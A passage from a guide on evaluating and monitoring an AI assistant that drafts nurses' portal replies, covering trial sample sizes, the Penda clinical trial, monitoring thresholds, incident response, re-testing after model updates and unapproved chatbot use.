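The twelve clinics can avoid most of this problem by randomly choosing one of the two nurses in each clinic to receive drafts. The portal should also assign messages to the two nurses in turn, or the nurse with drafts may end up with the easy ones. Someone should check the access list every week, because a configuration error at Penda briefly gave the tool to some clinicians who were supposed to work without it.

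### What clinicians did with the red alerts

The same panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, neutral in 4.0%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. The last group included 11 alerts (1.1%) where they rated the advice clearly unsafe or inappropriate.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their decision justified in only 28.4%.

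Clinicians often didn't follow good advice, or followed only part of it, which may be one reason why treatment failures didn't clearly fall. Penda's earlier study had used coaching and peer rankings to get clinicians to act on warnings, but the trial added no incentives or enforcement, so it measured the tool's effect when clinicians chose how to use it. Nobody knows whether fuller adherence would have prevented failures, and a clinician who followed all 1,000 alerts would also have followed the 42 that the panel thought unsafe or inappropriate. The review covered only cases in which the tool raised a red alert, so it doesn't measure how often the tool stayed green when it should have warned.

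### Process measures and outcome measures

A process measure records what staff did, such as whether a note was complete. An outcome measure records what happened to the patient. Deployers like process measures because they are available quickly and change readily. The Penda trial shows the risk of relying on them alone, since a health system that looked only at the ratings would have concluded that patients were getting better care and probably better health.

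Better records can leave outcomes unchanged for several reasons. About 98% of the patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, which leaves little room for improvement. Outcomes also depend on things no clinician controls, such as whether the patient can afford the medicine. Penda's care was already fairly good by local standards, with regular audits and feedback.

The ratings may overstate the tool's benefit. Clinicians could copy its suggestions into the record that the experts judged, so some of the better diagnoses and plans may reflect the software's wording rather than better care. This suspicion has some support, because the groups did not clearly differ on three actions that can be counted: correct use of antibiotics for fever, treatment of new hypertension and referral of malnourished children. Those groups were small, though. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents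 per patient, compared with 4 cents for running the model, but that analysis was done after the fact and leaves out staff and software costs.

For drafted replies, a good process measure is the share of side-effect replies that contain everything a panel judged essential, such as the question about falls. The outcome that matters is whether the dizzy patient falls again, but serious falls after a portal message will be too rare to measure across twelve clinics. A compromise is the share of patients who write, phone or visit again about the same problem within seven days. These repeat contacts are common enough to measure and reflect what happens to patients more directly than a rating does. They are also ambiguous, because some are appropriate, such as a call from a patient who was told to call back if her dizziness continued, so a clinician should read a sample of them.

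### How many patients a comparison needs

The Penda trial was large, but its designers had planned to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Smaller effects need far more patients. The standard formula for each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%:

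*n* = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.000025 ≈ 10,800

That is 10,800 patients in each group, nearly five times the roughly 2,300 for a fall to 1%, because the difference is half as large.

Patients of the same clinician also tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying the sample size by 1.5. The total for both groups then becomes about 32,400 patients. At the rate Penda recruited, that would take about 40 weeks instead of 12.

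Repeat contacts are more common, so detecting a change in them takes fewer messages. To detect a fall from 20% to 15% (invented rates), the clinics need about 900 side-effect messages per group before adjusting for clustering. They will need more if nurses don't use a draft for every reply. The comparison has to count every message assigned to a nurse with drafts, including those she answers without one, because otherwise she could reserve the drafts for simple cases.

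| Share of replies that start from a draft | Repeat contacts with drafts available | Messages needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% | 900 |
| 50% | 17.5% | 3,800 |
| 15% | 19.25% | 44,000 |

The usage rates in the Stanford study would be too low for a useful comparison, so the plan requires that half of side-effect replies start from a draft before the comparison begins. Many products may never reach that rate. In that case the clinics don't need a trial to judge the assistant, because it takes more staff time than it saves unless staff use more than a quarter of the drafts.

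Even at 50%, the clinics can't prove a benefit in nine weeks. They would have 2,700 side-effect messages, equivalent to about 900 per group after adjusting for clustering, which gives a 95% interval of about 3.7 percentage points either side of the result. They can, however, decide beforehand how much worse a result they would accept. If they set the limit at a rise of 5 points, an assistant that makes no difference to patients would pass about three times in four. Without a limit set in advance, a committee may mistake the lack of a significant difference for evidence that the assistant does no harm.

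### Trials against speed

People who want faster release can point out that the Penda trial tested GPT-4o. The trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and OpenAI had moved on to stronger models well before *Nature Medicine* accepted the paper in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues call their results "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability". They also estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Penda's clinics would need almost two and a half years to enroll that many, and the people running the trial decided not to extend it.

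Waiting can also harm patients. If the tool prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, then in a trial of 32,400, the 16,200 patients without it would suffer about 81 failures that it could have prevented. This is a serious objection to waiting in a health system where ordinary care contains as many errors as Penda's did.

But the argument assumes that the tool works, which is in dispute. If the true effect were at the other end of the interval, one extra failure per 1,000 patients, going without the tool would spare the same 16,200 patients about 16 failures. Without the trial, Penda would have had excellent ratings of its notes and no reason to doubt that patients were recovering better.

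Newer models only partly weaken the case for trials. A measurement of GPT-4o's accuracy goes out of date when a better model appears, but the finding that clinicians fully followed about a fifth of red alerts will probably last longer because it is about people and workflow. Clinicians who weren't acting on the advice would have gained little if it had been sound in 99% of cases instead of 92%.

Much of the conflict disappears if the comparison is part of the release. Twelve clinics can't train everyone in one week, so some nurses will have to wait anyway, and choosing them by lot adds almost no work. The case for a full trial before wide use is strongest where no clinician checks the software's output before it affects the patient, as with a chatbot that gives advice or a system that renews prescriptions. For appointment messages, a full trial would be a waste of effort. Replies about side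 effects fall in between, and a nine-week comparison that can rule out a large harm seems about right for them. A trial big enough to show a modest benefit would need many organisations to pool their patients, which is a job for a health system, a research funder or a vendor with hundreds of customers.

### Wider use

If the comparison goes well, the remaining 12 nurses receive the assistant over four weeks, three clinics at a time, in random order. By then there is no second reader, and the project team has stopped visiting. Results often get worse at this point, so the clinics should compare the share of drafts left unchanged and the time spent on each review in the first month with the figures from the comparison. After that, the clinics move to routine surveillance.

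Each new message type starts in the supervised pilot, because nurses have to learn what a bad draft of that kind looks like. When the model version changes, the assistant returns to silent running. The 60-day delay that the clinics asked for in the contract leaves time for two weeks of hidden drafts and a graded sample of 300 before the vendor retires the old version.

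## Monitoring, incidents and changes after launch

The acceptance test, the rehearsal and the comparison show how the assistant behaved on the dates they were run. It can later change in ways nobody at the clinics chose, while the product's name and the nurse's screen stay the same.

### What can change under the same name

The examples in this table are invented.

| What changes | Example | Early sign |
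|---|---|---|
| The model | The vendor moves to a newer version | Drafts become noticeably longer or shorter overnight |
| Its instructions | The vendor adds "be brief" after another customer complains | Replies ask fewer questions |
| The record system | An update renames telephone notes, and the software stops finding them | Fewer requests to the model contain a note |
| The patients | A new weight-loss drug brings questions that the test set didn't include | The mix of messages shifts |
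| Staff use | Nurses stop opening the chart entries beside the draft | Review times fall |

Under the contract, the clinics must be told about changes to the model, its instructions and the chart selection, but they have to detect any other changes themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* says this kind of monitoring is necessary for clinical AI in general, because new patients, coding systems or upstream data can alter a model's behaviour even if nobody modifies it.

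New features can also appear without notice. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides healthcare to veterans, gives its staff Microsoft's Copilot Chat. The tool couldn't search the web when inspectors reviewed it, but the VA later reported that it could, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). In Australia, the medical-device regulator spent a year reviewing software that writes visit notes. Tracey Duffy, an official at the regulator, said the review had found "scope creep" and AI that influences clinicians' decisions, according to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026).

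### A monitoring plan for the drafted replies

This plan is also invented. It assumes that nurses now use half of the 400 daily drafts.

| Measure | Sample | Threshold | Who looks | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that include a telephone note | All, daily | Half the usual share | Records-system manager | Switch off drafts until someone finds the cause |
| Drafts blocked for a chart mismatch | All, as they happen | One | Records-system manager | Switch off drafts |
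| Messages past the four-hour limit | All, daily | Two days in a week | Lead nurse | Move staff to the queue |
| Harmful errors in side-effect replies sent from drafts | 60 a week, at random | One severe error, or four of any kind in four weeks | A clinician from another clinic | Severe: switch off drafts. Four: bring back the second reader |
| Planted errors that nurses catch | 48 a month | Fewer than 22 | Clinical owner | Retrain, and reduce the number of drafts per nurse |
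| Repeat contacts within seven days | All side-effect messages, monthly | Five points above the figure in the comparison | Clinical owner | Read a sample of the cases |

Grading the weekly sample takes four hours at four minutes a reply, and the sample detects changes slowly. The alarm threshold is four or more harmful replies among the 240 graded over four weeks. If 0.5% of side-effect replies are harmful, false alarms will be rare, because a four-week sample will reach the threshold only about 3% of the time. If the rate rises to 2%, a given four-week sample will catch the rise about 71% of the time. Otherwise, the clinics would continue for longer without knowing about it.

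Automatic counts are faster because they cover every draft. If 12% of requests normally include a telephone note, about 48 of every 400 should have one, and a drop to none would be obvious the same day. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar check on the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) in each query, because a sudden change could mean the model is behaving differently.

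Each row needs a named person who can act on it. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* warns that feedback from users may never reach anyone with the authority to change the system. At the twelve clinics, a nurse who complains about odd drafts only to a colleague has not reported the problem, so the review screen should have a button that sends the draft and her comment to the clinical owner.

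### Reading a falling edit rate

Software can easily record how often nurses edit drafts, so vendors like to report it. Suppose nurses edited 50 of every 100 drafts they used in the first month and 30 of every 100 six months later. The invented figures below show two ways this could happen.

| Per 100 drafts used | First month | Later, if drafts improved | Later, if review weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
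| Drafts that need a correction | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Of these, corrected by the nurse | 24 | 8 | 12 |
| Sound drafts edited for style | 26 | 22 | 18 |
| Edit rate | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Faulty drafts sent uncorrected | 6 | 2 | 18 |

The edit rate is 30% in both later cases, but nine times as many faulty replies reach patients when review has weakened. The clinics should also compare edit rates within each message type, because the overall rate falls if nurses learn to request drafts only for easy messages.

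Blind re-review measures the quality of the assistant's drafts. A clinician reads a mix of first-month and recent drafts, without the dates or the nurses' edits, and marks the ones that need correction. If she marks 30% of the old drafts and 10% of the new ones, the drafts have improved. Comparing her corrections with the nurses' edits also shows how many faults the nurses fixed.

The clinics measure the nurses' vigilance directly by planting errors. The vendor adds a few faulty drafts to the live queue, each addressed to a made-up patient so that no real patient is left waiting for care. If a nurse approves one, the software blocks it and immediately shows her what was wrong. Nurses should know that the clinics do this, but not when the faulty drafts will appear.

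With two planted drafts per nurse each month, the 24 nurses would see 48. If they normally catch 60%, a threshold of fewer than 22 catches would give a false alarm in about 2% of months and would detect a fall to 40% about three times in four. Two drafts a month are far too few to judge an individual nurse, so the clinics should use only the group's result. Neither method seems to have been tested as a routine check on drafted replies. Planted errors may keep nurses more alert, so the measured catch rate could be somewhat higher than it would be without them.

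### Monitoring shared capabilities

A health system with dozens of AI tools can't run a plan like this for each one. Kellogg and colleagues argue that it shouldn't try, and that monitoring each task separately could miss faults that several tasks share.

The argument starts from the older predictive models used in hospitals. Developers train a sepsis predictor for one task on one set of patients, and it predictably gets worse as patients change, so it makes sense to monitor it on that task. Developers don't train a general language model specifically to summarise one hospital's notes. It can still fail at that task, but the likely causes are its prompts, the material it receives and the software around it, which several tasks may share.

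Kellogg and colleagues group tasks by the underlying model and the capability they use, such as summarising, translating or answering questions. They imagine a hospital where one model writes hospital summaries, visit notes and discharge instructions. In each task, the model occasionally leaves out information, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. After combining reports from all three tasks, the hospital finds that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length, and it fixes all three by shortening the input.

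A hypothetical example shows why combining results across tasks helps. Suppose graders check 200 outputs a month from each of three tasks and normally find two omissions per task. One month they find five in each. Chance alone would produce five or more in a given task about one month in 19, so none of the three results looks alarming by itself. But the combined total is 15, when six is normal, and chance would produce 15 or more only about one month in 700.

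Combining results across tasks can also hide a fault. If the same rise to five omissions affected only one task out of ten, the total would be 23 instead of 20, and the change could easily be missed. A hospital therefore needs to track both the combined total and the count for each task. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses still need individual oversight, and that one fix may not work for every task.

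One proposal is to keep the work manageable with two tiers of review, in which software and other language models screen outputs often and people examine the flagged cases. People also have to check the automatic screening from time to time. Clinics therefore need to read some drafts that it did not flag, since flagged drafts can't show what it misses.

The proposal is plausible but untested. Kellogg and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital and report no data from live use, and many of their measures have no validated automatic version. The twelve clinics have only one drafting tool, so they would gain little from adopting the proposal on their own. Their vendor could gain much more by combining omission reports from all its customers, which is another reason for the clinics to insist that it tell them about faults found elsewhere.

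### How common monitoring is

Evaluation before launch seems fairly common. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes interviews with 27 US healthcare leaders in May and June 2026. Of the organisations using outside AI tools, 92% had evaluated them, but only 44% of leaders reported having a dedicated testing environment. The leaders meant different things by "validation", from checking that a workflow runs to tracking accuracy over time.

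Evidence on monitoring after launch is thinner and less encouraging. In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026) cites a review of 12 clinical AI studies. Nearly all had involved clinicians before deployment, but none described a formal way for them to keep overseeing the tool afterward. Yesil doesn't name the review, so the claim rests on his short account. He also writes that monitoring was "entirely absent", which the finding doesn't establish, because a hospital may have monitoring that a study doesn't mention. *From Algorithm to Bedside* states that most deployed tools are never systematically re-evaluated, but gives no figure.

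The VA inspection is much better evidence, although it covers only one organisation. The VA offers staff two general chat tools, VA GPT and Copilot Chat, that they may use with patient information. Inspectors found 135 prompts shared among staff and classed 79 of them as clinical. Of those 79, 56 were for writing clinical notes and 17 were for producing summaries.

The VA had classed Ambient AI Scribe, a separate note-writing tool, as "high-impact", which required testing before deployment and ongoing monitoring. It had not classed the chat tools as high-impact, even though staff were using them for similar work. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a chat tool writes new text, which can go straight into a patient's record.

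The inspectors then searched the VA's patient-safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of safety, because the reporting form had no category for AI and the VA couldn't identify which records AI had helped write. In a study the inspectors cite, AI clinical documentation contained invented content at a rate of 1.5%, and 44% of that content was judged serious enough to affect care if left uncorrected. With error rates anywhere near that, the absence of reports more likely means that staff didn't recognise or record AI's part in incidents.

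The inspectors identified a risk but reported no cases of harm. They recommended that the VA define permitted uses, consider extending the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools, and add AI to its safety programmes. The VA agreed to the first recommendation in principle and to the other two in full, with a target date of April 2027. The twelve clinics can avoid the same gap more easily by having the software mark each AI-drafted reply in the patient's record from the first day.

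### When something goes wrong

In this invented incident, the record system's supplier installs a Thursday-night update that renames telephone notes, so the drafting software no longer finds them. At three on Friday afternoon, the records-system manager sees that none of the day's 320 requests included a telephone note, when about 38 should have.

She tells the person on duty, who switches off all drafts, not only the side-effect ones, because the cause is not yet certain. The switch must leave the emergency phrase list running, because patients still need it when nurses write their own replies.

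Next, the clinics export the day's requests, drafts, final replies and version numbers, along with the current settings. They do this before the vendor starts repairs, because a repair could overwrite the settings that caused the fault.

The log alone can't identify the affected patients, because it doesn't include notes that the software never fetched. The manager has to match the 160 replies sent from drafts that day against the telephone notes in the record system. She finds 19 patients with a recent note. A doctor reads those cases in about an hour and a quarter and decides that the note would have changed four replies. One of them told the dizzy patient to keep taking her tablet, although she had phoned about a fall.

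The doctor phones all four patients before the clinics close. A portal message would be quicker but might go unread until Monday. She tells each patient that software helped draft the reply and missed a note, gives the corrected advice, asks how they are, and explains how to complain. Counsel can help with the wording later but shouldn't delay the calls. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) includes patient communication and redress in a proposed framework for clinical AI, alongside monitoring and incident investigation. Many of these duties are not yet law, so a deployer has to adopt them voluntarily.

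The clinics report the fault to the vendor the same day with an example that contains no patient details, and ask whether other customers have it. They also enter it in their own incident system and mark AI as a factor. Whether they must tell a regulator depends on the tool's legal status and the type of organisation. Under 21 CFR Part 803, US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have contributed to, but physicians' offices don't have to. The clinics can still send the FDA a voluntary report. According to Hospital + Healthcare's *How are AI models approved for use in health care?*, suppliers of regulated devices in Australia must report adverse events and comply with recalls, which includes notifying users immediately.

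The vendor corrects the name of the note on Monday. The clinics add a check that would have found the fault sooner. Each morning before opening, the live product drafts replies to 20 messages from made-up patients, one of whom has a fall recorded in a telephone note. The clinics enter the fault and the new check in the hazard log.

The committee verifies the vendor's fix before allowing drafts again. It reruns the 19 cases, confirms that each request now includes the note, and has a clinician read the new drafts. For the first two days after the restart, a second nurse reads every side-effect reply.

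### Why harm from a chatbot often leaves no trace

The clinics could reconstruct that Friday because they had a log. A patient who takes advice from a public chatbot usually leaves no comparable record. Digital Trends, describing a *Nature Health* paper, reports that a 60-year-old man asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride from his diet. He replaced table salt with sodium bromide and went to hospital with bromide poisoning, hallucinations and paranoia. His doctors couldn't see the conversation, so they couldn't establish exactly what the chatbot had told him.

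Such a case is counted only if the patient connects the illness with the advice and mentions it, the clinician writes it down, and someone reports it to a body that collects such cases. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions (2025)* adds that after a catastrophe, hardly anyone is likely to search the patient's chat history. The chart will then record bromide poisoning but not the advice that led to it.

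The *Nature Health* paper calls for AI companies to give users access to their chat histories and build systems that flag harmful advice. For now, when a patient has unexpectedly stopped a drug or started a supplement, nurses at the clinics can ask where the idea came from, note the answer, and invite the patient to share any AI conversation that prompted it.

### Re-testing after an update

Australia's regulator, the TGA, points out that updates need review if they could change how a note-writing tool works. When its model version changes, the drafting assistant goes through the 360-case acceptance test again and then returns to silent running.

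Comparing only the number of failures can hide new ones. Suppose the old and new versions each fail 12 of the 360 cases, but eight of the new version's failures are cases that the old one handled well. The update has fixed eight problems and introduced eight others, perhaps including a missed emergency. A clinician should read every case that passed before and fails now. Because answers vary from run to run, the clinics should first run the old version twice to see how many results change by chance.

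Smaller changes can be tested on fewer messages. The 60 hard cases and 100 ordinary ones might be enough for a new line in the instructions, and the 20 morning messages might be enough for a routine update to the record system. The test set also goes out of date. Replacing 50 of the ordinary messages each year would bring in new drugs and kinds of question, while results on the rest of the set could still be compared with earlier ones.

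### Working without the assistant

Switching off the drafts is safe only if staff can do the work by hand. In the earlier example, with its invented timings, each draft a nurse uses saves one minute and each one she rejects wastes 20 seconds. If nurses use half of the 400 drafts, an outage adds about 2 hours 13 minutes of work a day across the group. If the product improves and they use 90%, an outage adds about 5 hours 47 minutes a day, or 29 minutes per clinic.

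A better assistant is therefore harder to switch off, so the person on duty may hesitate to do it. This gets worse if the group has already cut nursing hours to match the time saved. The clinics should keep enough spare staff time to cover an outage and agree in advance which messages can wait until the next day. Appointment questions usually can, but staff should answer messages about side effects the same day.

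Kellogg and colleagues recommend that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI, partly because a failing model is difficult to take offline if they have lost those skills. One morning a month without drafts would give the nurses this practice and show whether the queue stays within the four-hour limit.

### Unapproved chatbots

Monitoring covers only the tools that clinics know about. *Shadow AI*, an opinion piece by Castro, a physician, describes an emergency department at three in the morning. The hospital's approved tool is behind two logins and runs only on a desktop, while the chatbot on the doctor's phone opens with one tap. The scene is an illustration, not data, but it shows why someone under pressure will probably choose the quicker tool, even if it has no privacy agreement and leaves no log.

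Many clinicians may also not know which tools are allowed. TechTarget's *Survey* reports on a March 2026 poll of 355 US doctors and nurses for Wolters Kluwer Health, a company that sells information products to clinicians. Almost half used generative AI at work every day, but only 27% said their organisation had a published policy on it. About half of that 27%, or roughly one in seven of all respondents, knew of a policy that listed approved and unapproved tools.

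The clinics' own rules could push staff towards public chatbots. The intended-use statement forbids nurses to ask the drafting tool clinical questions, and it excludes messages about children and pregnancy. These restrictions are sensible, but the questions will still come up. If the clinics provide no approved way to look up an answer, some nurses will ask chatbots on their phones. Blocking chatbot sites on clinic computers wouldn't stop that, and the clinics would lose the network records showing how often staff visit those sites.

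The clinics could instead run a short, anonymous quarterly survey of which tools staff used and what the approved one couldn't do. Kellogg and colleagues suggest recognising and supporting people who report their private uses, so that the organisation can monitor those uses. The VA's shared prompts at least let inspectors see what staff were asking the tools to do. The clinics should also time how long the approved tool takes to open on an ordinary shift. If it needs two logins and 40 seconds, a single sign-on may prevent more unapproved use than another policy reminder.
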